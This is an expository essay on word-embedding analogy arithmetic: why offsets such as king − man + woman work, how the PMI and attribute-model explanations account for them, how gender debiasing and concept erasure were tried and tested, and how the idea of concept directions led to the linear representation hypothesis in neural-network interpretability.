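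Human ratings also give some evidence that offsets matter. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* reports on 390 people who rated how well the two halves of an analogy matched. When language models and earlier human volunteers had completed the same analogy differently, the raters tended to prefer the completion whose offset in GloVe was more parallel to the offset in the question. Greater similarity to c didn't raise the ratings and, if anything, lowered them. Across individual completions, though, the ratings correlated only modestly (0.19) with how well the offsets matched.

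### Separating the words with a hyperplane

Related words can share a direction even when their offsets are not parallel. Suppose one country is at (0, 0) and its capital is at (1, 3), while another country is at (0, 3) and its capital is at (1, 0). The offsets from country to capital are (1, 3) and (1, −3), which have a cosine of −0.8 and so point in nearly opposite directions. But a vertical line halfway between the two groups separates the countries from the capitals, and the direction perpendicular to it, (1, 0), leads from countries to capitals. In a space with more dimensions, the flat boundary that separates the groups is called a hyperplane.

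Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes*, tested this idea on 19 published sets of word vectors. The mean cosine between offsets in BATS relations ranged from 0.05 to 0.11, so the offsets were closer to perpendicular than to parallel. For each relation, the researchers held out one pair and used the rest to find the hyperplane that separated the two groups of words by the widest margin. They then moved from the held-out source word in a direction perpendicular to the hyperplane and looked for the nearest words, without excluding any.

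Scores ranged from 0 to 1, depending on how many of the right answers a method found and how highly it ranked them. On the word2vec vectors trained on Google News, taking the nearest words to the source scored 0.20, adding the average offset scored 0.35, and using the hyperplane direction scored 0.51. The hyperplane direction did best on all 19 sets.

The average offset did fairly well considering how irregular the individual offsets are. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each pair. If all offsets have the same length and a cosine of 0.1 with one another, a new offset has a cosine of about 0.29 with the average of 49 others. This would also explain why averaging ten example pairs helped in 2013.

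The direction worked for words left out of the fitting. This is better evidence than separating the fitted words, because a hyperplane can nearly always separate a hundred points in 300 dimensions, however they are labelled. But a separating direction is a weaker kind of linearity than a shared offset. The fitting uses only the two groups of words and ignores which country goes with which capital, so shuffling the pairs wouldn't change the direction. It represents something like being a capital rather than being the capital of France. The method can find *Paris* only if *Paris* is also close to *France*.

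### Overclaiming in 2013 and since

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig claimed that related pairs have roughly the same offset. This was too strong even for inflections, whose offsets have a common component but mostly differ. Their evidence was accuracy on a test, with no baseline that left out the offset. Still, they tested the method only on inflections, where later measurements found the most regularity. The claim became harder to defend when the word2vec papers extended it to capitals, currencies and other facts.

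Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues mentioned the ban, but later retellings often left it out. Responses to the first version of Nissim and colleagues' paper showed that many researchers didn't know about the ban. Lee and colleagues report the poor results on BATS, but their introduction describes the test as a search for the nearest vector and doesn't mention the ban.

Pictures also made the offsets look more regular. Researchers often illustrate analogies by using principal component analysis to flatten the vectors onto the two directions in which they vary most. Schluter pointed out that if the countries form one cluster and the capitals another, the picture will show both clusters, and the lines joining each country to its capital will look roughly parallel even if the original offsets were not.

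According to *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022), word vectors would form exact parallelograms only under strong conditions of statistical independence between words. Some deviation is therefore expected from the word statistics and does not mean the vectors are faulty.

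## Why word statistics produce parallel offsets

Word2vec is trained only on which words occur near each other, not on analogies. Any similarity among a relation's offsets must therefore come from the co-occurrence counts and from how training turns them into vectors. Levy and Goldberg worked out how training does this a year after the first results.

### What skip-gram's dot products measure

Skip-gram with negative sampling learns to tell a word's true neighbours from randomly drawn words. For each true pair of a word and its neighbour, the program also receives *k* fake pairs, and it estimates the probability that each pair is true. This estimate is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the dot product of the word's vector w and the neighbour's vector c.

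Suppose a pair occurs 60 times in the text, while chance alone would produce 4 occurrences. With k = 5, the program meets the same pair about 20 times as a fake. The best estimate is therefore 60 out of 80, or 0.75, and the dot product that gives 0.75 is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), showed that the best value for any pair is

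w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how many times more often two words co-occur than they would by chance. In the example, it is log(60/4), or 2.71. Subtracting log 5 (1.61) gives 1.10 again.

Word statistics can be arranged in a table with a row for every word, a column for every context word, and PMI minus log k in each cell. Factorising this table means finding a vector for each row and each column so that the dot product of a row vector and a column vector reproduces the cell where they meet. Computational linguists had used PMI tables since about 1990, and Levy and Goldberg concluded that skip-gram was factorising one without ever constructing it.

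The equation is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its own best value. In Levy and Goldberg's experiments on Wikipedia, the vocabulary had 189,533 words, so the table had about 36 billion cells. With one fake pair per true pair, skip-gram's training score was 31% off the best possible value with 100-dimensional vectors and 7% off with 1,000-dimensional ones. Words that never occur together cause a different problem, because their PMI is minus infinity and no two vectors have that dot product.

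### From probability ratios to offsets

Write p(c|w) for the probability that a neighbour of the word w is c, and p(c) for the overall frequency of c. PMI is then log p(c|w) − log p(c). If we subtract the equation for *queen* from the equation for *king*, both p(c) and k cancel:

(v(king) − v(queen)) · c = log [p(c|king) / p(c|queen)]

The dot product of an offset with a context vector therefore measures how many times more common that context word is near one word than near the other. (Word2vec actually draws its fake neighbours from a flattened version of the word frequencies, but that changes only a term that depends on c, which cancels too.)

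Suppose that *man* and *woman* have the same ratio as *king* and *queen* for every context word. The two offsets then have the same dot product with every context vector, so they are equal if the context vectors span the space. If the vectors didn't span it, the offsets could differ along a direction at right angles to all of them without changing any dot product. With tens of thousands of context words and only a few hundred dimensions, the context vectors rarely fail to span the space.

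This example uses invented probabilities and only two context words, *he* and *crown*, whose overall frequencies are 0.01 and 0.0001. Because k is 1 and the context vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each word's vector consists of its two PMI values.

| Word | p(he\|word) | p(crown\|word) | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.020 | 0.002 | (0.69, 3.00) |
| queen | 0.005 | 0.002 | (−0.69, 3.00) |
| man | 0.020 | 0.00005 | (0.69, −0.69) |
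| woman | 0.005 | 0.00005 | (−0.69, −0.69) |

In a simple example, *he* is four times as common near *king* as near *queen*, and four times as common near *man* as near *woman*. *Crown* is far more common near *king* and *queen* than near *man* and *woman*, but equally common near both words in each pair. The offsets king − queen and man − woman are therefore both (log 4, log 1), or about (1.39, 0), so king − man + woman is exactly queen. If the context vectors were not aligned with the axes, the coordinates would change but the offsets would still be equal.

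Real words don't match so neatly. *Queen* can also mean a bee or a rock band, so the *king*-to-*queen* ratios for *hive* and *guitar* have nothing to do with men and women. Each such mismatch adds something to the offset that other pairs don't share.

### GloVe's argument

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, reached nearly the same equation from the other end. They began with the ratios and asked what kind of vectors would represent them. Their example was *ice* and *steam*, with probabilities from 6 billion words of text:

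| Context word | p(word\|ice) | p(word\|steam) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| solid | 0.00019 | 0.000022 | 8.9 |
| gas | 0.000066 | 0.00078 | 0.085 |
| water | 0.0030 | 0.0022 | 1.36 |
| fashion | 0.000017 | 0.000018 | 0.96 |

The ratio of a context word's probability near *ice* to its probability near *steam* is large for *solid* and small for *gas*. It is close to 1 for *water*, which is common near both words, and for *fashion*, which is rare near both, because neither helps to tell ice from steam. Unlike raw probabilities, ratios show which context words distinguish one word from another.

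Pennington and colleagues then looked for a function that takes two word vectors and a context vector and returns the ratio. They required it to depend only on the difference between the two word vectors because "vector spaces are inherently linear structures". To get a single number, they took the dot product of that difference with the context vector. This equals the first word's dot product with the context vector minus the second's. The function has to turn that subtraction into the division in the ratio, which the exponential does. So w · c must equal log p(c|w), up to a constant for each word.

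GloVe fits its vectors directly to the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts. Word pairs that occur at least 100 times get full weight, and rarer pairs get less (about 0.18 for a pair seen ten times). Pairs that never occur get no weight, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. When both models were trained on the same 6 billion words with 300 numbers per word, GloVe scored 71.7% on the 2013 analogy test and skip-gram scored 69.1%.

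This argument only partly explains parallel offsets. Differences between GloVe vectors represent ratios because Pennington and colleagues designed them to. Parallel offsets also require two different pairs of words to have the same ratios. Whether they do depends on the text, and a table comparing *ice* and *steam* can't show it because it contains only one pair.

### Explanations from 2015 to 2019

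The derivation with *he* and *crown* assumes that dot products equal PMI and that ratios match. Later theories were attempts to justify one of these assumptions or to derive parallel offsets from weaker ones.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, set out to explain why short vectors should fit PMI at all. They imagined text as the product of a topic that drifts slowly through space. At each step the topic is a vector t, and the probability of each word w is proportional to e^(t · v(w)). Two neighbouring words come from almost the same topic, so they are likely to appear together when that topic points along the sum of their vectors. Averaging over all topics in d dimensions gives, approximately,

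log p(w, w′) = |v(w) + v(w′)|² / 2d − 2 log Z

log p(w) = |v(w)|² / 2d − log Z

where Z is a constant. Expanding the square and subtracting leaves PMI(w, w′) = v(w) · v(w′) / d.

Arora and colleagues also identified a gap in the earlier explanations. In real vectors, the error in the PMI equation seems to be larger than the difference between the best answer to an analogy question and the runner-up, so it could in principle make every answer wrong. They argued that short vectors reduce the effect of this error. An offset with 300 numbers has to fit tens of thousands of equations, one for each context word, and much of the error averages out in the fit.

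This argument assumes isotropy, meaning that word vectors are spread evenly in every direction. An even spread keeps Z nearly the same for every topic. Arora and colleagues reported that their vectors were spread fairly evenly. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) objected in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that an even spread would make all the main directions of the PMI table equally strong, whereas in Wikipedia their strengths vary widely. They also thought it implausible that the space of meanings would have no preferred directions, since analogies seem to line up with its strongest ones.

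In *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*, Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017) started from paraphrase instead. One word paraphrases a set of words if its neighbours have the same distribution as the neighbours of the whole set, as *queen* might for *royal* and *woman*. They proved that the paraphrasing word's skip-gram vector is then the sum of the vectors of the words in the set, provided that all words are equally frequent. Real text doesn't meet this condition, because a few words are extremely common and most are very rare, a pattern known as Zipf's law.

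Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, dropped the assumption that words are equally frequent and kept track of the errors. On their account, *king* is to *queen* as *man* is to *woman* if the set {king, woman} paraphrases the set {queen, man}. The sum of the PMI vectors in one set then equals the sum in the other, plus error terms. One error term measures how far the sets are from being true paraphrases, and the rest measure how far the words in each set are from being statistically independent. This account is more general and makes the errors in imperfect analogies explicit, but it explains the arithmetic only where those errors are small or cancel.

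*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proves exactly when a set of word pairs shares a single offset. The proof uses the sum of PMI(x, y) and log p(x, y), which corresponds to the distance between two words. The pairs share an offset if and only if this sum is the same for every pair, the first words of any two pairs have the same sum as their second words, and the four words' rows in the table lie in one plane. For the pairs (*king*, *queen*) and (*man*, *woman*), the second condition means that *king* and *man* have the same sum as *queen* and *woman*. These are roughly the conditions for a parallelogram, which has equal opposite sides and all its corners in one plane. The proof requires vectors that reproduce the table without error, although the paper also discusses why analogies can tolerate some noise.

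Their condition involves how often *king* and *queen* occur together. But Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos found in 2020 that analogies still work when the two words in a pair, such as *king* and *queen*, never appear in the same sentence of the training text. The difference between the two words must therefore be recoverable from the other words around them.

### Words as lists of attributes

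Korchinski and colleagues proposed a model of text in which each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female. Each attribute multiplies the probability that two words co-occur by its own factor, independently of the others. In the simplest version, an attribute of strength s contributes a factor of 1 + s if the two words agree on it and 1 − s if they don't.

Suppose words have two attributes, royalty with a strength of 0.64 and gender with a strength of 0.36. Agreeing on an attribute multiplies two words' co-occurrence by 1 plus its strength, and differing multiplies it by 1 minus its strength. *King* and *queen* agree on royalty and differ on gender, so they co-occur 1.64 × 0.64 = 1.05 times as often as chance. *King* and *woman* differ on both, so they co-occur 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23 times as often as chance. Changing a word from male to female multiplies its co-occurrence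 with any given word by the same factor whether or not the changed word is royal, so the ratio between *king* and *queen* exactly matches the ratio between *man* and *woman*.

To get vectors from such a table, we can break it into patterns called eigenvectors. Each eigenvector gives every word a number and has a strength, called its eigenvalue. It contributes to each cell the product of the two words' numbers and the eigenvalue, and adding up the contributions of all the eigenvectors reproduces the table. If we keep only the K strongest patterns, a word's vector lists its number in each pattern, multiplied by the square root of that pattern's eigenvalue. For a table like this one, no other vectors of length K have dot products that fit the cells more closely in the least-squares sense.

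The royalty and gender table has four patterns. The strongest is the same for every word. Next come royalty, gender, and the product of royalty and gender, which is positive for *queen* and *man* and negative for *king* and *woman*:

| Word | Constant | Royalty | Gender | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.48 |
| woman | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.48 |
| king | 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.48 |
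| queen | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

With two numbers per word, *king* and *queen* have identical vectors. With three, *king* minus *man* plus *woman* exactly equals *queen*. With four, they no longer match, because the fourth number is −1.44 in the sum but 0.48 in *queen*, and the word nearest to the sum is now *king*. The longer vectors describe the table better but do worse on the analogy.

Taking the logarithm of the table removes the product pattern, because the logarithm of a product is a sum in which each attribute contributes its own term. Korchinski and colleagues proved that in their model, analogies from the logarithmic table are exact once the vectors are long enough to hold all the attributes, however strong or weak the attributes are. Without the logarithm, analogies are nearly exact only if the attributes are weak and similar in strength and if each word's vector has at most one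 more number than there are attributes. When the strengths vary widely, the product of two strong attributes can outrank a weak attribute, and the patterns for products mix with those for single attributes.

The model accounts for four observations:

- The strongest eigenvectors already separate words by meaning.
- Accuracy on analogies first rises as vectors get longer.
- The logarithm improves accuracy.
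- Analogies survive the removal of their own word pairs.

Earlier work had reported all four, so they are not advance predictions, but Korchinski and colleagues checked them again on Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the 2013 analogy questions. The logarithmic table gave higher accuracy than the raw one, and its accuracy levelled off as the vectors grew longer. The difference was larger in the GloVe experiments, where Pennington and colleagues made vectors of 300 numbers by compressing the counts. Vectors made from raw counts scored 7.3% on analogies, while those made from the logarithms of the counts scored 60.1%.

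For the removal test, Korchinski and colleagues erased the cells for all pairs in a relation, such as *king* with *queen* and *man* with *woman*, and recomputed the vectors. They found that accuracy barely fell. In the model, eight attributes give 256 words and 65,536 cells, and each word has just one partner that differs from it only in gender, so erasing those pairs changes 256 cells, or 0.4% of the table. The gender pattern remains in all the other cells because *king* and *queen* also differ in how often they occur near every other male and female word.

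A real language doesn't have a word for every combination of attributes, and the model also works when words are missing. With 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words, which removes over 97% of the table, and added noise to what remained. The vectors still solved analogies very well. Noise did hurt performance when the vectors had too many entries, because the extra entries recorded patterns in the noise.

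The model doesn't explain why attributes should act independently. Assuming independence guarantees matching ratios, so Korchinski and colleagues replace the old assumption with a more intuitive one, then show how much disruption the model can withstand. They acknowledge that words with several senses, such as *bank*, don't fit well, and that some attributes form hierarchies, since being a mammal, for instance, only makes sense for an animal.

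### Learning one direction at a time

The attribute model describes the text and assumes that training will find the strongest patterns. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) studied the training itself in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. Word2vec's equations are too hard to solve, so they replaced its training objective with a polynomial that approximates it when the dot products are small. They also gave each word a single vector instead of separate centre and neighbour vectors, and adjusted how much each pair of words counts.

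The simplified program factorises a table whose cells are close to PMI. If two words co-occur r times as often as expected by chance, their cell contains 2(r − 1)/(r + 1). For r = 3, the cell is 1 and PMI is 1.10. The two values differ greatly for words that never co-occur, where the cell is −2 and PMI is minus infinity.

Training starts from small random vectors. Along each eigenvector of the table, the vectors grow slowly, then quickly, then level off. This takes about (1/λ) log(λ/s), where λ is the eigenvalue and s is the starting value. If s is 0.0001, an eigenvector with λ = 4 emerges after about 2.6 units of time and one with λ = 2 after about 5.0. The program therefore learns one direction after another, strongest first, until it runs out of dimensions. Stopping early has the same effect as using vectors with fewer dimensions. Karkada and colleagues derived this for vanishingly small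 starting values, and one step of their argument is not yet fully rigorous. However, training runs with ordinary settings followed the predicted curves closely.

They trained on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 and 200 numbers per word. The first direction corresponded to biography, with names such as *Jones* and *Scott* closest to it. Government came next, then geography. The hundredth direction had no obvious meaning. On the 2013 analogy questions, with the question words excluded from the answers as usual, the various vectors scored as follows:

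| Source of the vectors | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0 |
| Simplified word2vec, by training | 65.1 |
| Simplified word2vec, by direct factorisation | 66.3 |
| PMI table with negative values set to zero | 50.6 |
| PMI table | 8.4 |

The bottom row shows that the best short approximation to the PMI table, in the least-squares sense, is nearly useless for analogies. The 2014 result is often misread on this point. It showed only that skip-gram would reproduce the table if its vectors were long enough. Word pairs that hardly ever co-occur have huge negative values in the table, and the approximation uses most of its capacity to fit them. Levy and Goldberg had already noticed part of this problem. Their uncompressed PMI table, with negative values set to zero, came within a ten-thousandth of a percent of the best training score, yet it got at most 47% of the questions about word forms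 right, against 63% for skip-gram. They suspected that skip-gram benefits from giving more weight to frequent pairs. The logarithm therefore helps only if it is kept from going to minus infinity, which Korchinski and colleagues did by adding 0.01 to every cell before taking logarithms.

An offset usually doesn't match any single direction that training finds. Karkada and colleagues found that a handful of the strongest directions accounted for most of what the offsets between verb forms such as *went* and *going* had in common. Many of these directions related to history or change over time. The offsets in a relation looked statistically like one common vector plus random noise, drawn separately for each word pair. The common vector was close to the average offset in every relation they examined.

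This agrees well with the average cosine of 0.295 between the offsets of inflections in the standard word2vec vectors. If the offsets are equally long and their noise is unrelated, the common vector accounts for about 30% of an offset's squared length and noise accounts for the rest.

The first dimensions of the word vectors add mainly signal and later ones mainly noise, so as more are added, king minus man plus woman ends up at a wider angle from queen. Analogy accuracy often stays high even as the offsets become less parallel. Karkada and colleagues found that adding dimensions also moves the words farther apart, which leaves fewer wrong answers near the target.

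### Which relations should have an offset

All these explanations require two conditions. First, dot products must roughly track the logarithms of probabilities, which is a property of how skip-gram and GloVe learn. Second, a given distinction must change the probabilities of context words by similar factors whichever pair of words expresses it, which is a property of the text.

Grammatical relations come closest to meeting the condition on text. Levy and Goldberg pointed out that questions about word forms depend on very common context words, such as *the*, *each*, *many*, *will* and *had*. *Many* is more frequent before plurals than singulars whether the noun is *bananas* or *students*, so the ratios should be similar from noun to noun. No similar set of context words distinguishes *sofa* from *couch* in the same way that it distinguishes other pairs of synonyms. This fits the finding that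 offsets are most consistent for inflections and show almost no consistency for synonyms and other dictionary relations, although researchers knew that result before anyone used the ratios to explain it.

Even very regular statistics don't always produce parallel offsets. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues considered attributes that vary continuously, such as the time of year. How often two months co-occur in Wikipedia depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. They derived from this that the vectors for the months should form a closed loop, whose main component is a circle, and word vectors trained on Wikipedia did form one. The loop remained at moderate vector lengths when they removed every sentence that mentions two months, since many other words also vary with the season. On a circle,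 the step from January to February points the opposite way from the step from July to August, so "one month later" has no single offset, even though it is as regular a relation as "female counterpart of".

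## How the idea of concept directions reached deep networks

An offset is the difference between two words' vectors, so it gives no score to a single word such as *nurse*. Researchers now use directions to score a single activation in a language model. That required turning a relation between two words into a property of one input, and moving from word vectors to the hidden layers of deep networks.

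### A gender score for a single word

The first step was to replace the offsets between individual word pairs with a single direction for a concept. Tolga Bolukbasi and four colleagues did this for gender in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*. They wanted to remove gender stereotypes from the standard word2vec vectors, so they needed to measure gender in words such as *nurse*, which have no male or female counterpart. They began with ten pairs, including *she* and *he*, *daughter* and *son*, and *Mary* and *John*. The ten offsets were "not parallel in practice", partly because each pair carries its own stereotypes. They therefore used principal component analysis to find one direction, g, that accounted for most of the variance in the offsets, a larger share than any single direction would for ten random vectors.

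Any word w then gets a gender score, the dot product w · g. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the simpler offset between *she* and *he*, and found that *homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* were the most female occupations, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* the most male. The scores correlated at 0.51 with American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was, and at 0.81 with scores from GloVe vectors trained on different text. But the scores were small. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with g was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for random directions in 300 dimensions.

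To remove the stereotypes, they replaced each neutral word's vector with w − (w · g)g and scaled the result back to length 1. If g is (1, 0) and *nurse* is (0.6, 0.8), *nurse* becomes (0, 1). Words that have a gender by definition, such as *queen*, kept their gender component, and a further step made the two words in each chosen pair equally distant from every neutral word. Crowd workers judged 19% of the 150 top-scoring analogies for *she* and *he* to be stereotyped before the change and 6% afterwards. Accuracy on the 2013 questions about word forms stayed at 57%.

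Bolukbasi and colleagues also hoped to reduce what they called indirect bias, an association between two neutral words that comes from gender. *Receptionist*, for example, was closer to *softball* than to *football*, and by their measure gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to *softball*. After the projection, *receptionist* moved down the list of occupations nearest *softball*, and *infielder* moved up. They concluded that their method reduced indirect bias, but they had only a few examples like this one and no independent measure.

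### What the projection left behind

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) recovered most of the information about gender after the projection, so it did not all lie along g. They also tested GloVe vectors from a 2018 team led by Jieyu Zhao. The team had changed the training to concentrate information about gender in the last number of each vector, so that they could then drop that number.

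From the supposedly neutral words, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 that had originally scored as most female and the 500 that had scored as most male. They had a program sort these words into two clusters without gender labels. They also trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 words to predict which gender a word had originally leaned towards, and tested it on 4,000 others. Finally, they counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male.

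| Test | word2vec | word2vec, debiased | GloVe | GloVe, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender (%) | 99.9 | 92.5 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Classifier predicts original gender (%) | 98.3 | 88.9 | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Correlation of a profession's original score with its number of male neighbours | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Guessing would score about 50% in the first two rows. After debiasing, *nurse* is no closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. This is less surprising given how small the gender scores were. Removing a component of 0.08 reduces a vector's squared length by less than 1%, so a typical occupation's distances to other words barely change.

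The most extreme words make the test fairly easy. The female end of the list includes *breastfeeding* and *bra*, and the male end includes *training camp* and *rookie*, so a classifier that can tell sport from childcare will do well. Gonen and Goldberg see such associations as the real danger, though one could object that they are information about topics and not about gender. A program that screens job applicants could learn to prefer certain male-associated words and then extend the preference to other male-associated words, without ever using *he* or *she*.

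The gender direction g was still meaningful, since it had predicted people's ratings. But the failure showed that a direction can measure a concept without capturing all the information the vectors contain about it. The fact that g measured gender well was therefore no reason to expect that deleting g would remove all the information about gender.

### Erasing a concept more thoroughly

Suppose female-associated words have an average vector of (1, 0.5) and male-associated words (−1, −0.5), where the first number is the component along the gender direction g and the second relates to topic. Projecting out g leaves averages of (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), so a classifier can still use the second number to distinguish the two groups.

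Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues dealt with this in 2020 by repeating the projection. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict gender, projects out the direction the classifier used, and repeats both steps on what remains until new classifiers do no better than guessing. Each round can remove gender information that earlier rounds missed, but it also removes a dimension, including anything else the vectors recorded there.

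LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one step. It relies on a theorem about linear classifiers that minimise a standard loss, as logistic regression does. Such a classifier can do no better than giving every input the same answer if and only if the groups have the same average vector. In the example, we can make the averages equal by projecting out (2, 1), the direction of the difference between them, instead of (1, 0). LEACE chooses the linear adjustment that equalises the averages while changing the vectors as little as possible, in the least-squares sense. Removing one direction can therefore be enough to stop linear classifiers from distinguishing the groups, provided the direction comes from the words being neutralised, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues had taken theirs from ten other pairs.

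A non-linear classifier can separate two groups even when their averages are equal. If one group lies at (0, 0) and the other is split evenly between (2, 0) and (−2, 0), both have an average of (0, 0), but their distances from the origin distinguish them perfectly. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier was non-linear, and so are the later layers of a deep network, so information that LEACE hides from a linear classifier may still affect what the network does. LEACE's guarantee also applies only to the kind of data and the labels used to fit it, so the averages may no longer match on other kinds of text.

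### Pictures, and then hidden layers

The comparison between word vectors and hidden layers is nearly as old as word2vec. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied networks that classify handwritten digits and photographs. The team, which included Ilya Sutskever, who had also worked on the second word2vec paper, collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit in a hidden layer, then the images whose activations extended furthest along a random direction in the same layer. The two kinds of set looked equally coherent to them. They concluded that the meaning was in the space as a whole rather than in individual units, and called the word-vector findings "similar, but even stronger".

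Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye. Their result complicates later claims about special directions, because if a random direction also picks out images that look alike, finding a direction that seems meaningful is weak evidence that the network uses it.

Two years later, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, repeated the king and queen arithmetic with faces. They used a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and trained it against a second network trained to distinguish its pictures from real ones. They took the random numbers behind pictures of smiling women, subtracted those for neutral women, added those for neutral men, and got pictures of smiling men. Results from one picture of each kind were unstable, so they averaged the numbers for three.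 They also built a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right. Adding it to the numbers behind other random faces turned those faces, so a direction could now be applied to a single input.

These sums used the generator's inputs, not its internal activations. They show that a deep network can respond to its input in a surprisingly regular way. The evidence was a set of selected pictures with no accuracy score, whereas the word vectors had been scored for accuracy.

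A less famous experiment in the same paper did use a hidden layer. Radford and colleagues drew 52 boxes around windows in generated bedrooms and trained a linear classifier to predict, from activations near the end of the generator, whether a location was inside a box. They then switched off the 200 channels to which the classifier had given positive weights, and the generator mostly produced doors or mirrors in place of windows. This experiment is closer to current work on language models than the face arithmetic is, because it used a linear classifier to find a concept and then intervened on it.

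Other papers computed face directions from larger groups of faces. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) cites the king and queen example and describes a glasses vector, the difference between the codes for faces with and without glasses. *Improving Variational Autoencoder with Deep Feature Consistent and Generative Adversarial Training* (2019) describes a smile vector, the difference between the average codes of 2,000 smiling and 2,000 non-smiling faces. This procedure needs two groups but no matched pairs, like the hyperplanes that separate countries from capitals.

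Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned this into a general method for hidden layers. To find a direction for stripes, a user supplies pictures of striped things and some random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in a chosen layer, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary is the *concept activation vector*. Kim and colleagues then measured how much a small step in that direction would raise or lower the network's score for *zebra*. They summarized the results as the share of zebra pictures for which the step raised the score. The method doesn't require pairs or an analogy, and the network doesn't need to have been trained on labels for stripes.

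Kim and colleagues pointed out that the method always returns a direction, even for a meaningless set of pictures. They therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discarded concepts with inconsistent results. This guards against noise, but a direction can still mix one concept with another. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a direction for *CEO*, pinstripes came first, probably because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures. Kim and colleagues offered concept activation vectors as a tool for studying concepts that people choose. They didn't claim that networks store all their information as directions.

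### A general claim and its name

That claim came from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who proposed in *Zoom In* that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks" and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. They labelled the claim speculative and based it on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They gave seven lines of evidence that certain neurons detect curves. In one, rotating an image gradually silenced one curve neuron and activated the neuron for the next angle.

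Each neuron corresponds to a direction, the one in which only that neuron's activation changes. Olah and colleagues needed other directions because some neurons responded to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers suspected that networks spread some features across several neurons to fit more features in, which they called superposition.

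In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested that idea in very small networks and named the assumption behind it the "linear representation hypothesis". Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on concept activation vectors, was a co-author, as was Chris Olah. Their list of motivating results begins with word embeddings and the king and queen equation, which they print with an equals sign, followed by the face arithmetic and then interpretable neurons.

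Elhage and colleagues cited the word-vector result with a "but see" pointing to Levy and Goldberg's 2014 paper on combining similarities. Their original reference list omits the work by Linzen, Rogers, Schluter, Nissim and Fournier on how much the test had inflated the arithmetic's apparent success. It also omits Bolukbasi and colleagues and Gonen and Goldberg, although the text uses a gender direction in word embeddings as an example. Elhage and colleagues did give their own reason why deleting a direction might go wrong. If features overlap because there are more of them than dimensions, removing one feature's direction also removes parts of others.

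### Did the hypothesis come from word vectors?

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah traced the intuition behind the hypothesis "all the way back to famous word embedding results, and even further", and wrote that the 2022 paper had tried to pin it down. This is good evidence of what the team had in mind, particularly since the 2022 list puts word embeddings first. But it is a brief recollection from two years later, and "even further" could refer to other sources.

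The work on vision neurons is a strong candidate for one of the sources. It supplied the term *feature*, the problem of neurons with several meanings, and the idea of superposition, which the 2022 experiments studied. Elhage and colleagues also thought of a feature in terms of neurons, roughly as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. These ideas don't depend on whether king minus man plus woman equals queen in word vectors.

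Researchers also had a practical reason to use linear classifiers. A linear classifier can't compute much, so if it can identify a property from a network's activations, the network probably did most of the computation needed to identify it. In 2015 Radford and colleagues described fitting linear models to a network's features as a common way to judge the features' quality. They used this method themselves and reached 82.8% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs. Kim and colleagues cited both this kind of work and word vectors as precedents. In this kind of work, the linearity comes from the classifier, and many successes with linear classifiers can make linear representation look like a discovery about networks in general.

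An even older source is neuroscience. Suppose a group of neurons has to represent four shapes in four colours. It could use 16 neurons, one for each combination, or eight, with four for shape and four for colour. It could also use a distributed code, which spreads each shape and colour over many neurons. Each shape or colour then corresponds to a pattern of activity, which is a direction in activation space. Elhage and colleagues discussed such codes and noted that neuroscientists often write about directions in activation space, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no established name for the linear representation hypothesis in neuroscience. Hinton had trained his family-tree network on distributed codes in 1986, well before word2vec.

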